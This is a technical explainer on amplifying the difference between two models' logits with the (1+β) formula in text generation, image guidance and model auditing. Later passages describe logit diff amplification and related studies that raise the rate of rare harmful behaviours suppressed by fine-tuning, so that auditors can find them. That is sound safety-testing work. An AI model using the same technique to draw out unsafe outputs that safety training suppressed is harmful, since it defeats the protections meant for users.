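# Amplifying the difference between two models' predictions: the (1+β) combination of logits in text generation, diffusion guidance and model auditing

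## How a language model chooses the next token, and where a second model comes in

A language model generates text one small piece, or token, at a time. It computes a score for each candidate token from the text so far, and anyone who runs the model can alter those scores before a token is picked. One family of methods does this with a second model. Both models score the same candidates, and the method amplifies the difference between the first model's scores and the second's. Researchers have developed versions of this operation under several names for generating text, generating images and inspecting trained models. These versions use nearly the same arithmetic but different kinds of second model.

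### From scores to probabilities

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but a twelve-word German title in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) breaks into 27 tokens. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens it can produce, usually tens of thousands or more. The model uses the text so far (the context) to compute a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be negative and has no unit. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

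Jurafsky and Martin work through the prompt "So long and thanks for" with the vocabulary cut down to four tokens. The logits are 1.2 for *all*, 0.9 for *the*, 0.1 for *your* and −0.5 for *that*. To get probabilities out of these, the softmax function raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

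Here the four exponentials are roughly 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to 7.49, so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same amount to every logit would not change the probabilities, because it would multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so only the differences between logits matter. The logit for *all* is 1.1 higher than the logit for *your*, and e to the power 1.1 is about 3, so *all* is about three times as probable.

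People who work with these models usually use the logarithms of probabilities. The log-probability of *all* is the natural logarithm of 0.44, about −0.81, and the log-probability of *that* is about −2.51. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes very small, whereas log-probabilities add up. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every candidate (2.01 in this example), so a method that compares candidates can work with either.

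### Picking one token

The program then needs a rule for choosing the next token. The simplest is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so this prompt always continues with *all*. The program adds the token to the context, runs the model again, and repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end. Greedy decoding is normally used for problems where a stray word could spoil the answer, but in open-ended writing it tends to produce bland, repetitive text.

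The other basic rule is sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability, so *all* comes up about 44% of the time and *that* about 8%. Sampling from the full list tends to drift off topic, whereas greedy decoding tends to repeat itself. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of that year, the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that tracks several high-probability continuations at once, ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university. Pure sampling drifted to cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a mention of lunch.

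Holtzman and colleagues attribute the problem to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together have substantial probability. Suppose 30,000 unsuitable tokens have a probability of one in 300,000 each. Together they hold a tenth of the total probability, so a random draw will select one of them about once in ten tokens. A bad token also affects the text after it, since the model has to continue from it. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), a paper on machine-written stories, notes that a model has not seen such mistakes during training.

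Two common remedies are temperature and truncated sampling. Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number τ before the softmax. A τ below 1 widens the gaps between logits and favours the leading tokens, approaching greedy decoding as τ nears zero, while a τ above 1 flattens the distribution. Truncated sampling discards the least probable tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens (ten in the story-writing paper). Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

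| Next token | Logit | Plain softmax | τ = 0.5 | τ = 10 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *all* | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| *the* | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| *your* | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.16 |
| *that* | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

Holtzman and colleagues proposed the nucleus rule because no single k fits every context. A small k cuts off most of the reasonable next words when there are hundreds of them, and a large k admits unsuitable ones when only one or two are reasonable. Rescaling then raises the probabilities of those unsuitable words. A threshold on total probability lets the number of candidates grow and shrink with the context.

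None of these rules can reverse the order of two tokens. In every column of the table, *all* is at least as likely as *the*, and *the* is at least as likely as *your*. Temperature makes the probabilities more or less even, and truncation removes the least likely tokens, but neither can make *your* more likely than *all*. That requires new information from outside the list.

### Changing the ranking without retraining

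Developers first pretrain a model, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the network) until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text without necessarily doing what the text asks. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that, when asked to translate "The small dog" into French, carried on in English with the dog crossing the road. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of material, shifting the weights that pretraining produced. Developers fine-tune base models on instructions paired with good responses, then often on human judgements of which response is better, and also on specialised text such as medical notes or computer code.

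Fine-tuning works, but with tens of billions of weights it takes a lot of computation, and it yields one fixed model, so making the effect a little stronger or weaker means training again. Rewording the prompt takes far less computation, but *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to generate text from a model, notes that slight changes of wording can shift a model's performance considerably. According to the survey, intervening during generation is attractive because it leaves the weights unchanged and the same procedure works with most models. The strength of the intervention is also just a number, which the operator can change between requests or set to zero.

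The general form of such an intervention adds a term to each logit before the softmax. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper about steering that companies do not disclose to their users, writes this as the model's own logit plus λ times an outside score, where λ sets the strength. The paper raises the concern that users may then receive text generated from probabilities that are not the model's own. The outside score can come from almost any source, such as a classifier that rates each candidate token for politeness. In methods that compare two models, it comes from the difference between their logits.

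### What the difference contains

Suppose a company takes a base model and fine-tunes it on letters from its customer-service desk, where "thanks for your patience" is a stock phrase. Give both versions the prompt from before. Let the fine-tuned model have the logits already in the table, and let the base model have 1.3 for *all*, 0.9 for *the*, −1.1 for *your* and −0.3 for *that*. (The second set is made up for the illustration.)

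Only a comparison of the two lists points to the letters. In the fine-tuned model, *your* comes third with a probability of 0.15, which could be ordinary English. In the base model it comes last with about 0.05, so fine-tuning has roughly tripled the chance of this token while hardly changing the others. The fine-tuned model's scores reflect everything it has learned, from grammar and common phrases to the new habit. The base model's scores reflect nearly all of that except the habit, so subtracting them cancels most of what the two models have in common. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to a large model and a much smaller one, where the difference brings out what the large model has learned and the small one has not.

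The expert is the model whose predictions the method amplifies, and the baseline is the model whose predictions it subtracts. Despite its name, the expert may well be the worse behaved of the two. The method amplifies the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability for a token to the baseline's. This equals the expert's logit minus the baseline's, apart from a constant that is the same for all candidate tokens.

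In words, the operation is to start from the expert's logit for each token and move it further away from the baseline's, by some multiple of the distance already between them. As a formula:

combined logit = (1 + β) × expert logit − β × baseline logit

The multiple β is the contrast strength. At β = 0 the baseline drops out and the expert is unchanged. At β = 1 the gap between the two models doubles, and in the example that is enough to reorder the list:

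| Next token | Expert logit | Baseline logit | Gap | Combined logit, β = 1 | Expert's probability | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *all* | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| *the* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| *your* | 0.1 | −1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| *that* | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

*Your* is now the most probable continuation, though it wasn't the most probable under either model alone. The program can pick a token from the new probabilities using any of the earlier rules, greedy or random. It then adds that token to both models' contexts and repeats the process for the next one.

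In the last row, the models also differ slightly on *that*, for reasons unrelated to customer service, and the formula amplifies this difference along with the interesting one. Subtraction removes what the two models share, but it can't separate the intended differences from the accidental ones. The result therefore depends heavily on how closely the baseline matches the expert in everything except the trait of interest.

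The method also needs both models' logits for every candidate at every step, over the same vocabulary. Anyone running open-weight models can read their logits, because the developers publish the weights. Companies that sell access to closed models generally reveal much less. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers report an error message indicating that the company's reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, though one developer still got some from GPT-5.1. Ordinary sampling controls are being removed too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Outsiders therefore do this kind of work mostly on open models, while developers of closed models can also use their own.

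### What people use it for

One early use was to keep a model from producing toxic text. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes a 2021 method that uses two helper models, one trained on text with the desired quality and the other on text with the undesired one. The method adds the difference between their predictions to the base model's predictions.

Contrastive decoding uses a smaller or less trained model as the baseline and aims to improve writing or reasoning. The idea is that dull and repetitive continuations are likely under any model, including a weak one, so subtracting the weak model's scores lowers theirs.

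Both sets of predictions can come from the same model. Context-aware decoding runs one language model twice, with and without a document in the prompt, and amplifies the difference the document makes to its predictions, so that the answer follows the document rather than what the model learned in training.

Image generators rely on a closely related method called classifier-free guidance. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Guidance compares the model's predictions with and without the user's prompt, then amplifies the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) includes a version for text, which works on the logits of a diffusion language model.

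In the newest of these uses, the person running the model may want to see bad behaviour rather than prevent it. Training sometimes leaves a model with a harmful behaviour so rare that ordinary testing misses it. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, takes the fine-tuned model as the expert and the model before fine-tuning as the baseline, as in the customer-service example, so that whatever the training added turns up more often. The method is now called logit diff amplification. It belongs to a wider effort to examine a new model through its differences from an older one, much as programmers use a "diff" tool to list the lines that changed between two versions of a file. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that this is useful because tests written by people cover only the risks those people have already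 thought of. The differences can also be informative without being used to steer generation. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' logits on a fixed collection of texts, looking for signs of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

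## The formula: what adding and subtracting logits does to probabilities

Programs apply the combination to logits but draw tokens from probabilities. In terms of probabilities, the combination multiplies the expert's probability for each token by (expert's probability / baseline's probability)^β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the customer-service example, *your* is about 3.2 times as likely under the fine-tuned model as under the base model. At β = 1, the multiplication turns its probability of 0.15 into 0.47, and rescaling brings that down to the 0.38 in the table.

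Researchers mostly use this same multiplication, but they write the strength with half a dozen different symbols and disagree on which value leaves the expert's predictions unchanged.

### From logits to a ratio of probabilities

For any one token, let p be its probability under the expert and q its probability under the baseline. The softmax gets p by dividing the exponential of the expert's logit by a total over the whole vocabulary, N. It gets q the same way with the baseline's total, M. Taking logarithms gives:

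expert logit = log p + log N

baseline logit = log q + log M

Put both into the combination:

(1 + β) × expert logit − β × baseline logit = (1 + β) log p − β log q + C

Here C is (1 + β) log N − β log M. Neither total depends on which token is under consideration, so C is the same for every token, and the softmax ignores anything added equally to all the logits. Dropping C and taking the exponential leaves:

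combined probability = p × (p/q)^β ÷ Z

Z is the sum of p × (p/q)^β over the vocabulary, which makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Since the constants cancel, a program can take logits from one model and log-probabilities from the other. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), a paper on controlling toxicity and sentiment, relied on this to steer OpenAI's GPT-3 Ada, because OpenAI's interface gave only the log-probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. Greedy decoding can also skip Z, because dividing every candidate by the same number doesn't change which one is largest.

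### An example with three tokens

Suppose there are only three candidates, A, B and C. The expert gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the baseline gives them 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

| Token | Expert (β = 0) | Baseline (β = −1) | Ratio p/q | β = −0.5 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
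| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

At β = 0.5 each ratio is replaced by its square root, so C's ratio of 4 becomes a factor of 2, which raises its 0.20 to 0.40. The factors for A and B are a little below 1 and give 0.456 and 0.278. The three numbers add up to 1.134, and dividing by that total gives C a probability of 0.35. At β = 1 the factor for C is the full 4, the total is 1.474, and C's probability is 0.54.

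C overtakes A at about β = 0.58. Below that point, greedy decoding still picks A, but random sampling already produces C much more often than it would from the expert alone. The crossing point follows from the odds of C against A, which start at 0.4 and grow by a factor of 4.8 (4 divided by 0.83) for every unit of β. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows that the logarithm of the odds between any two tokens changes linearly with β, because Z cancels out of the odds.

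A token can have a ratio above 1 and still lose probability. A small increase in β raises a token's probability only if its log-ratio is above the average over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. In the example, that average is 0.14 at β = 0. A token 10% more likely under the expert than under the baseline has a log-ratio of about 0.10, which is too low for it to gain probability when C is taking so much of the total.

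At β = 0, that average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the expert from the baseline, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

### Ways to read the product

Liu and colleagues describe their method as a product of experts, an older technique that combines models by multiplying their probabilities. Averaging two models leaves a token fairly likely as long as one of them gives it a high probability, whereas in a product, a single factor near zero makes the whole result small. The formula multiplies by the expert's probability and divides by the baseline's, so a token does best when it is likely under the expert and unlikely under the baseline. Dividing by a tiny baseline probability can inflate a token even if it is also very unlikely under the expert, so some versions add a plausibility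 mask.

The ratio also gives the odds that a token came from the expert, if a coin toss decided which of the two models produced it. For C, those odds are 4 to 1. O'Brien and Lewis use this interpretation to compare contrastive decoding to FUDGE, a method that steers a language model with a classifier. In their comparison, the classifier estimates the chance that a token came from the expert and not from the baseline. A higher β favours the tokens that would best identify the expert.

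*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han et al., 2023) points out that the log-ratio in context-aware decoding is the pointwise mutual information between the supplied document and the token, or how much more likely the document makes that token.

One reason to raise the ratio to a power, rather than add a bonus to the probabilities of the desired tokens, is that the power form solves an optimisation problem. *Lost in Contrast* (2026), a paper on answering questions about images, proves that a formula of this type is the unique best compromise between a high average log-ratio and a small KL divergence from the starting distribution. With the expert as the starting distribution, β sets how much divergence to accept for a given gain in the average log-ratio. No other distribution at the same KL divergence from the expert has a higher average log-ratio. This guarantee applies to each token separately,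 not to whole outputs.

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, prove a similar result for any number of models, provided that the weights given to the models sum to more than zero. The weights here are 1 + β and −β, which sum to 1. In one of their examples, β = 1, the expert is Llama 2 with an instruction to be formal, and the baseline is Llama 2 without it. When asked about pandas, the expert alone begins "Certainly! Pandas are fascinating creatures", while the combination begins "Certainly, user" and goes straight to the Latin name, *Ailuropoda melanoleuca*.

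### Special values and special baselines

Setting β to 0 gives the expert, and setting it to −1 gives the baseline, because the expert's weight is then zero. Values in between interpolate geometrically. For instance, β = −0.5 takes the square root of p × q and rescales it, which gives C a probability of 0.10 in the example, while a plain average would give 0.125. Positive values of β extrapolate past the expert along the line from the baseline's logits to the expert's.

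When β is below −1, the models swap roles. At β = −2, the combination is twice the baseline's logit minus the expert's, which is what β = 1 would give with the two models exchanged. Reversing the effect therefore means replacing β with −1 − β, not just changing its sign.

Reichherzer and colleagues use this whole line of distributions to study failures that safety fine-tuning has made rare. Their expert is the model before fine-tuning, which is the less safe of the two. It is at β = 0, the fine-tuned model is at β = −1, and they expect the failures to be more common at positive values of β.

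If the two models give every token the same probability at some step, every ratio is 1 and β has no effect at that step, even if the models differ elsewhere in the text. Shi and colleagues note that a document with no bearing on the next token leaves the output distribution unchanged, whatever the strength. This holds only if the weights sum to 1. If a program subtracted half the baseline's logit and left the expert's weight at 1, two identical models would produce half of each original logit. This is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 2, which makes the text more random.

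If the baseline is uniform, giving every token the same probability, its logits are all equal and cancel, leaving the expert's logits multiplied by 1 + β. This is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/(1 + β). At β = 1 the temperature is 0.5, and the probabilities in the example become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, with A further ahead and C further behind.

Real baselines are not uniform, but one may be nearly flat across a particular group of tokens, and within that group the formula mostly sharpens the model's distribution. In practice, then, some of its effect is the same as lowering the temperature. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) looked for this in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, using a language model with its prompt removed as the baseline for the same model with the prompt. The combination lowered the average entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is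 spread, from 5.4 to 4.7. It also changed the order of the leading tokens somewhat, which a change in temperature cannot do.

### Three models instead of two

DExperts, the method of Liu and colleagues, adds the difference between two helper models to a base model. With z for the base model's logits, and z⁺ and z⁻ for those of the helpers fine-tuned on desired and undesired text, the combination is:

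combined logit = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the base model's probability by the ratio of the two helpers' probabilities, raised to the power α. The helpers can be much smaller than the base model. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) describes the same arrangement with a different aim. Its method takes the change that long-reasoning training made to a small model's logits and adds it to a large model's logits.

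Now suppose there is no helper for the desired text, and the base model takes its place. Then z⁺ = z, and the formula becomes:

z + α(z − z⁻) = (1 + α)z − αz⁻

This is the two-model formula with β = α. Liu and colleagues tested it as the "anti-only" version of DExperts, which needs no examples of non-toxic text.

The base model can also replace the other helper, so that z⁻ = z. The formula then becomes z + α(z⁺ − z), which equals αz⁺ − (α − 1)z. The helper trained on desired text is now the expert, and β = α − 1. At α = 1, this version only reproduces the expert, while the anti-only version doubles the gap between its two models.

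With two separate helpers, changing the sign of α does reverse the effect exactly, because it swaps z⁺ and z⁻. Liu and colleagues, for example, use α = 3.2 to steer text towards positive sentiment and α = −3.2 to steer it towards negative sentiment.

### Temperatures, and the plain difference

A program can give each model its own temperature before combining them and then sample from the result at a third. Together with β, that makes four settings. O'Brien and Lewis show that only two numbers matter in the end, the total weight on the expert's logit (a) and the total weight on the baseline's (b):

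combined logit = a × expert logit − b × baseline logit

a = (1 + β) ÷ (sampling temperature × expert temperature)

b = β ÷ (sampling temperature × baseline temperature)

They fix both models' own temperatures at 1 and leave β and the sampling temperature adjustable. Any pair of weights a and b then corresponds to a sampling temperature of 1/(a − b) and a β of b/(a − b). The temperature controls how varied the text is, and β separately controls how far it moves from the baseline.

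A fairy tale from Dekoninck and colleagues shows why the conversion is useful. They take a model instructed to write like a child and subtract 0.6 times the same model instructed to write like an adult. In the resulting story, a unicorn "pooped ice cream". Their formula divides the weights by their sum, 0.4, so the actual weights are 2.5 and −1.5, and β is 1.5 rather than 0.6. Without the division, β would still be 1.5, but the effect would be the same as sampling at a temperature of 2.5, and the stories would be far more erratic.

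The conversion fails when a and b are equal, because a − b is then zero. This happens in the original form of contrastive decoding. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) scores each token by the expert's log-probability minus the baseline's, with no β. Dividing the (1 + β) formula's combined logit by β doesn't change the ranking of tokens, and it gives (1 + 1/β) times the expert's logit minus the baseline's. As β grows, 1/β approaches zero, so the formula approaches the plain difference used in contrastive decoding.

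In the three-token example, the plain difference ranks C first, B second and A last. B beats A because its ratio is 0.86 and A's is 0.83, even though A is much more probable under both models. With the (1 + β) formula, B does not pass A until β is about 18. If a program samples at an ordinary temperature instead of searching for the best score, a very large β puts almost all the probability on C. Because the plain difference depends only on the ratio and ignores how likely a token is under the expert, Li and colleagues rely on a plausibility mask to rule out absurd choices. O'Brien and Lewis dropped the equal-weight case after finding that it gave worse results than a smaller weight on the baseline.

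In their original experiments with GPT-2 models, Li and colleagues set the baseline's temperature to 0.5. This doubles the baseline's logits, so the weights were 1 on the expert and 2 on the baseline. No positive β can match this, because the (1 + β) formula always gives the baseline a smaller weight than the expert.

### Translating between the published versions

In image generators, classifier-free guidance combines estimates of the noise in a picture instead of scores for tokens. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) multiplies the estimate made with a class label by 1 + w and subtracts w times the estimate made without one. A noise estimate is approximately proportional to the gradient of the picture's log-probability, so adding and subtracting these estimates resembles adding and subtracting log-probabilities.

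| Version and symbol | Value that leaves the expert unchanged | β equals | Expert | Baseline | Plausibility mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts α, anti-only | 0 | α | Base model | Model fine-tuned on unwanted text | Yes, the base model's top-k or top-p tokens |
| DExperts α, two helpers | 0 (leaves the base model unchanged) | No single value | Helper fine-tuned on wanted text, added to a base model | Helper fine-tuned on unwanted text | Yes, as above |
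| Contrastive decoding, plain difference | None | Infinity, if both temperatures are 1 | Large model | Small model of the same family | Yes, a fraction of the expert's top probability |
| Contrastive decoding β | 0 | β | Large model | Smaller or less trained model | Yes, as above |
| Context-aware decoding α | 0 | α | Model with the document | Same model without it | No |
| Diffusion guidance w | 0 | w | Diffusion model with the label or prompt | Same model without it | No |
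| Language-model guidance γ | 1 | γ − 1 | Model with the prompt | Same model without it, or with a "negative" prompt | No |
| Logit diff amplification α | 0 | α | Fine-tuned model | Model before fine-tuning | No |

A "No" in the last column means the method doesn't remove tokens based on the expert's own probabilities. Goodfire and Shi et al. still use top-p sampling in some experiments, but they apply it to the combined probabilities, where an inflated token may already be near the top.

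Unlike the other weights, γ starts at 1 because its formula adds γ times the difference to the baseline's log-probability. Bayes' rule explains the offset when the baseline is the expert without its prompt. The ratio p/q is then proportional to the probability of the prompt given the token. The expert already contains one factor of this probability and the formula with β adds β more, so γ, which counts from the baseline, equals 1 + β. Ho and Salimans make the same point about guidance with a classifier, where a weight of w on a conditional model should in theory match a weight of w + 1 on an unconditional one. *Guidance* (2022), a tutorial on diffusion models, interprets the exponent as an inverse temperature that acts on the influence of the prompt without changing the rest of the distribution.

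Both ways of counting are currently used for images. In the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a guidance scale s of 1 means no guidance. In *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025), a scale φ of 0 means no guidance, and the baseline is a negative prompt that describes what the picture should not contain. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* uses the name `guidance_scale` for both formulas. In the three-token example, a setting of 1.5 gives C a probability of 0.35 if 1 means no guidance, and 0.72 if 0 means no guidance.

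Programmers also confuse the two conventions. SemanticDiff's *Fix wrong `do_classifier_free_guidance` threshold in ZImagePipeline* records a correction to the Diffusers software for an image model in which a guidance scale of 0 means no guidance. The code had turned guidance on only for values above 1, which is the right test for the other convention, so a user who set the scale to 0.8 would have got no guidance.

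The meaning of α also varies between methods. In DExperts, context-aware decoding and logit diff amplification, it is the strength, but in both versions of contrastive decoding it is the threshold for the mask, usually 0.1. The meaning of "baseline" varies too. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses it for the original model, whose predictions the method amplifies. The method subtracts a model fine-tuned on toxic proteins, so this "baseline" is what the table calls the expert.

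Even after conversion to β, the same value can have different effects on different pairs of models, because β multiplies a log-ratio whose size varies between pairs. Adding 1 to a token's logit takes β = 20 if its log-ratio is 0.05, but only β = 0.5 if its log-ratio is 2. Goodfire used β = 0.3 for models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and β = 20 for a model early in a training run, whose logits had barely changed.

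Reichherzer and colleagues suggest measuring the strength of amplification by the KL divergence of the combined distribution from the expert. In the three-token example, the divergence is 0.06 at β = 0.5 and 0.29 at β = 1, so doubling β more than quadruples the divergence. For longer texts, they sum the divergences at each token of the generated output, which requires no human judgement of the text. They tried the measure on six fine-tunings of one model. The same β had a different effect on each, but when they plotted the failure rate against KL divergence, the six curves roughly coincided over about four orders of magnitude.

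## Keeping out implausible tokens, and what the second model costs

Because the formula divides by the baseline's probability, it can promote a token that neither model would produce. The plausibility mask prevents this by restricting the choice to tokens to which the expert already assigns fairly high probability. The second set of predictions also adds computing time, and the formula can't be used with some pairs of models or some interfaces.

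### How an absurd token gets a high score

Li and colleagues give an example in which the correct next token is "1961". The expert gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the baseline gives it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both models give it a negligible probability, but the expert's is nearly 40,000 times the baseline's, so its log-ratio is 10.6, the highest in the vocabulary. "1961" has a much lower log-ratio, even though the expert gives it a probability of 0.1.

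Training does little to make such tiny probabilities accurate, because tokens this unlikely almost never come up. The difference between the two figures is therefore mostly noise. *PromptCD* (2026), which contrasts a model's predictions under a good prompt with its predictions under a bad one, describes the problem in terms of logarithms. The log-probability of "NetMessage" is about −19.6 under the expert and −30.2 under the baseline, and subtracting a large negative number produces a large positive score.

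The damage depends on β. Under the plain difference of log-probabilities, "NetMessage" gets the highest score. In the (1+β) formula, its tiny expert probability still counts against it, and at β = 1 its weight before rescaling is only about 0.0001. However, a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Suppose 30,000 of them had the same two probabilities as "NetMessage" (an extreme case), while the sensible tokens had ratios near 1. Random sampling would then pick one of the 30,000 about 0.009% of the time at β = 0, 1.7% at β = 0.5 and 77% at β = 1.

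The plain difference can also reject a token that is obviously right. Li and colleagues' models split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log-ratio is only 0.0006, and many bad continuations score higher. The (1+β) formula is much less prone to this. At β = 1, a token with an expert probability of 0.01 would have to be about 100 times as likely under the expert as under the baseline to match the score of "orn".

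### The plausibility mask

Li and colleagues deal with both failures by keeping a token only if:

expert's probability for the token ≥ α × expert's highest probability for any token

The cutoff is α times the probability of the most likely token, where α is between 0 and 1 and is usually 0.1. Tokens below the cutoff get a combined logit of minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a probability of zero. Since "1961" has a probability of 0.1, the cutoff there is at least 0.01, about three million times the probability of "NetMessage". After "unic", the cutoff is about 0.099, and all the tokens other than "orn" together have a probability of only about 0.01, so "orn" is the only candidate left and its log-ratio no longer matters.

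O'Brien and Lewis apply the same rule directly to logits. Both sides of the inequality contain the same softmax total, which cancels:

expert logit ≥ highest expert logit + log α

The logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3, so the usual mask keeps every token whose logit is within 2.3 of the top one.

In the customer-service example, the expert's logit for *your* is 1.1 below its logit for *all*, so *your* passes. At α = 0.5 the margin would shrink to 0.69, and the mask would remove the token that the contrast is meant to bring out, whatever the value of β. The mask is a drawback when looking for rare behaviour, because the tokens that lead to such behaviour may start far below a tenth of the top probability.

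DExperts, Liu and colleagues' method for reducing toxicity, applies top-k or top-p truncation to the base model's distribution before adding the difference between the helper models' logits. This difference can change the probabilities of the remaining tokens but can't restore any that were removed. Most of their experiments use top-p with p = 0.9.

The two rules can keep very different sets of tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, a mask with α = 0.1 keeps only the first token, while top-p at 0.9 keeps 41. With the four candidate tokens to follow "So long and thanks for", the mask keeps all four and top-p drops *that*.

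With the mask included, each step of generation looks like this:

```
expert_logits   = expert(text)
baseline_logits = baseline(text)

cutoff   = max(expert_logits) + log(alpha)
combined = (1 + beta) * expert_logits - beta * baseline_logits
combined[expert_logits < cutoff] = -infinity

probabilities = softmax(combined / temperature)
token = sample(probabilities)      # or take the most probable
text  = text + token               # both models continue from this
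```

The cutoff is computed from the expert's own logits, not the combined ones, and the sampling temperature is applied last. If a program divided the expert's logits by a temperature of 0.5 before computing the cutoff, an α of 0.1 would act like an α of about 0.32.

The mask remains common in recent work. *MACD* (2026) uses it with the (1+β) formula to answer questions about videos. The baseline is the same model with key objects and frames hidden from it. In the paper's notation, α is the strength and β is the threshold, the reverse of O'Brien and Lewis's usage.

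### How much of the improvement comes from the mask

Li and colleagues removed the mask from contrastive decoding with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, rose from about 18 to 200,000. Diversity rose to its maximum of 1.0 because random tokens rarely repeat a phrase. This test used the plain difference, the version most prone to selecting implausible tokens. O'Brien and Lewis found that the results hardly depended on α when β was below 1.

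The mask also improves random sampling without a baseline, so some of the improvement attributed to the contrast may come from the mask. O'Brien and Lewis tested the mask alone on school mathematics problems by setting β to 0 and leaving α at 0.1. When the model wrote one solution per problem, the mask alone helped because it brought sampling closer to greedy decoding. When the model wrote several solutions and the program took the most common answer, the mask alone didn't help but full contrastive decoding did, so the improvement in majority voting came mainly from the baseline.

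Studies of models that take both images and text suggest the opposite. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) examined methods meant to stop such models from reporting objects that aren't in the picture. One of them, visual contrastive decoding, uses the same model with a noisy copy of the image as its baseline. In one example, asked whether a picture contains a mobile phone, the model gives the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2%. Sampling would therefore produce a wrong "Yes" 8.8% of the time. The mask's cutoff is 9.12%, so it removes "Yes", and the model always answers this question correctly without any contrast.

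Yin and colleagues compared the methods on three models and three sets of yes-or-no questions. Visual contrastive decoding raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points over plain sampling, and the mask alone raised it by 1.2 to 1.6. The mask's share of the improvement ranged from about half to 93% across the nine comparisons, so their conclusion that it accounts for nearly all of the improvement is too strong.

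Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the test to captions and newer models in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the picture, so lower is better. Both contrastive methods use β = 1 and a mask with α = 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
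|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with only the least informative parts of the image | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Mask alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

In five of the six comparisons, adding the contrast to the mask made the captions worse. Greedy decoding, which uses neither, was best for every model. Bendre and colleagues also replaced the difference between the two sets of logits with random noise of about the same size. On LLaVA, random noise scored 51.4, compared with 57.2 for the noisy-image contrast, and roughly tied with the other contrast.

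These results are compatible with those of O'Brien and Lewis, who used a smaller model as the baseline and mostly compared their method with greedy decoding, where the mask alone changes nothing. But given these results, an improvement over plain sampling is weak evidence that the contrast helps, unless the experiment also tests greedy decoding or the mask alone.

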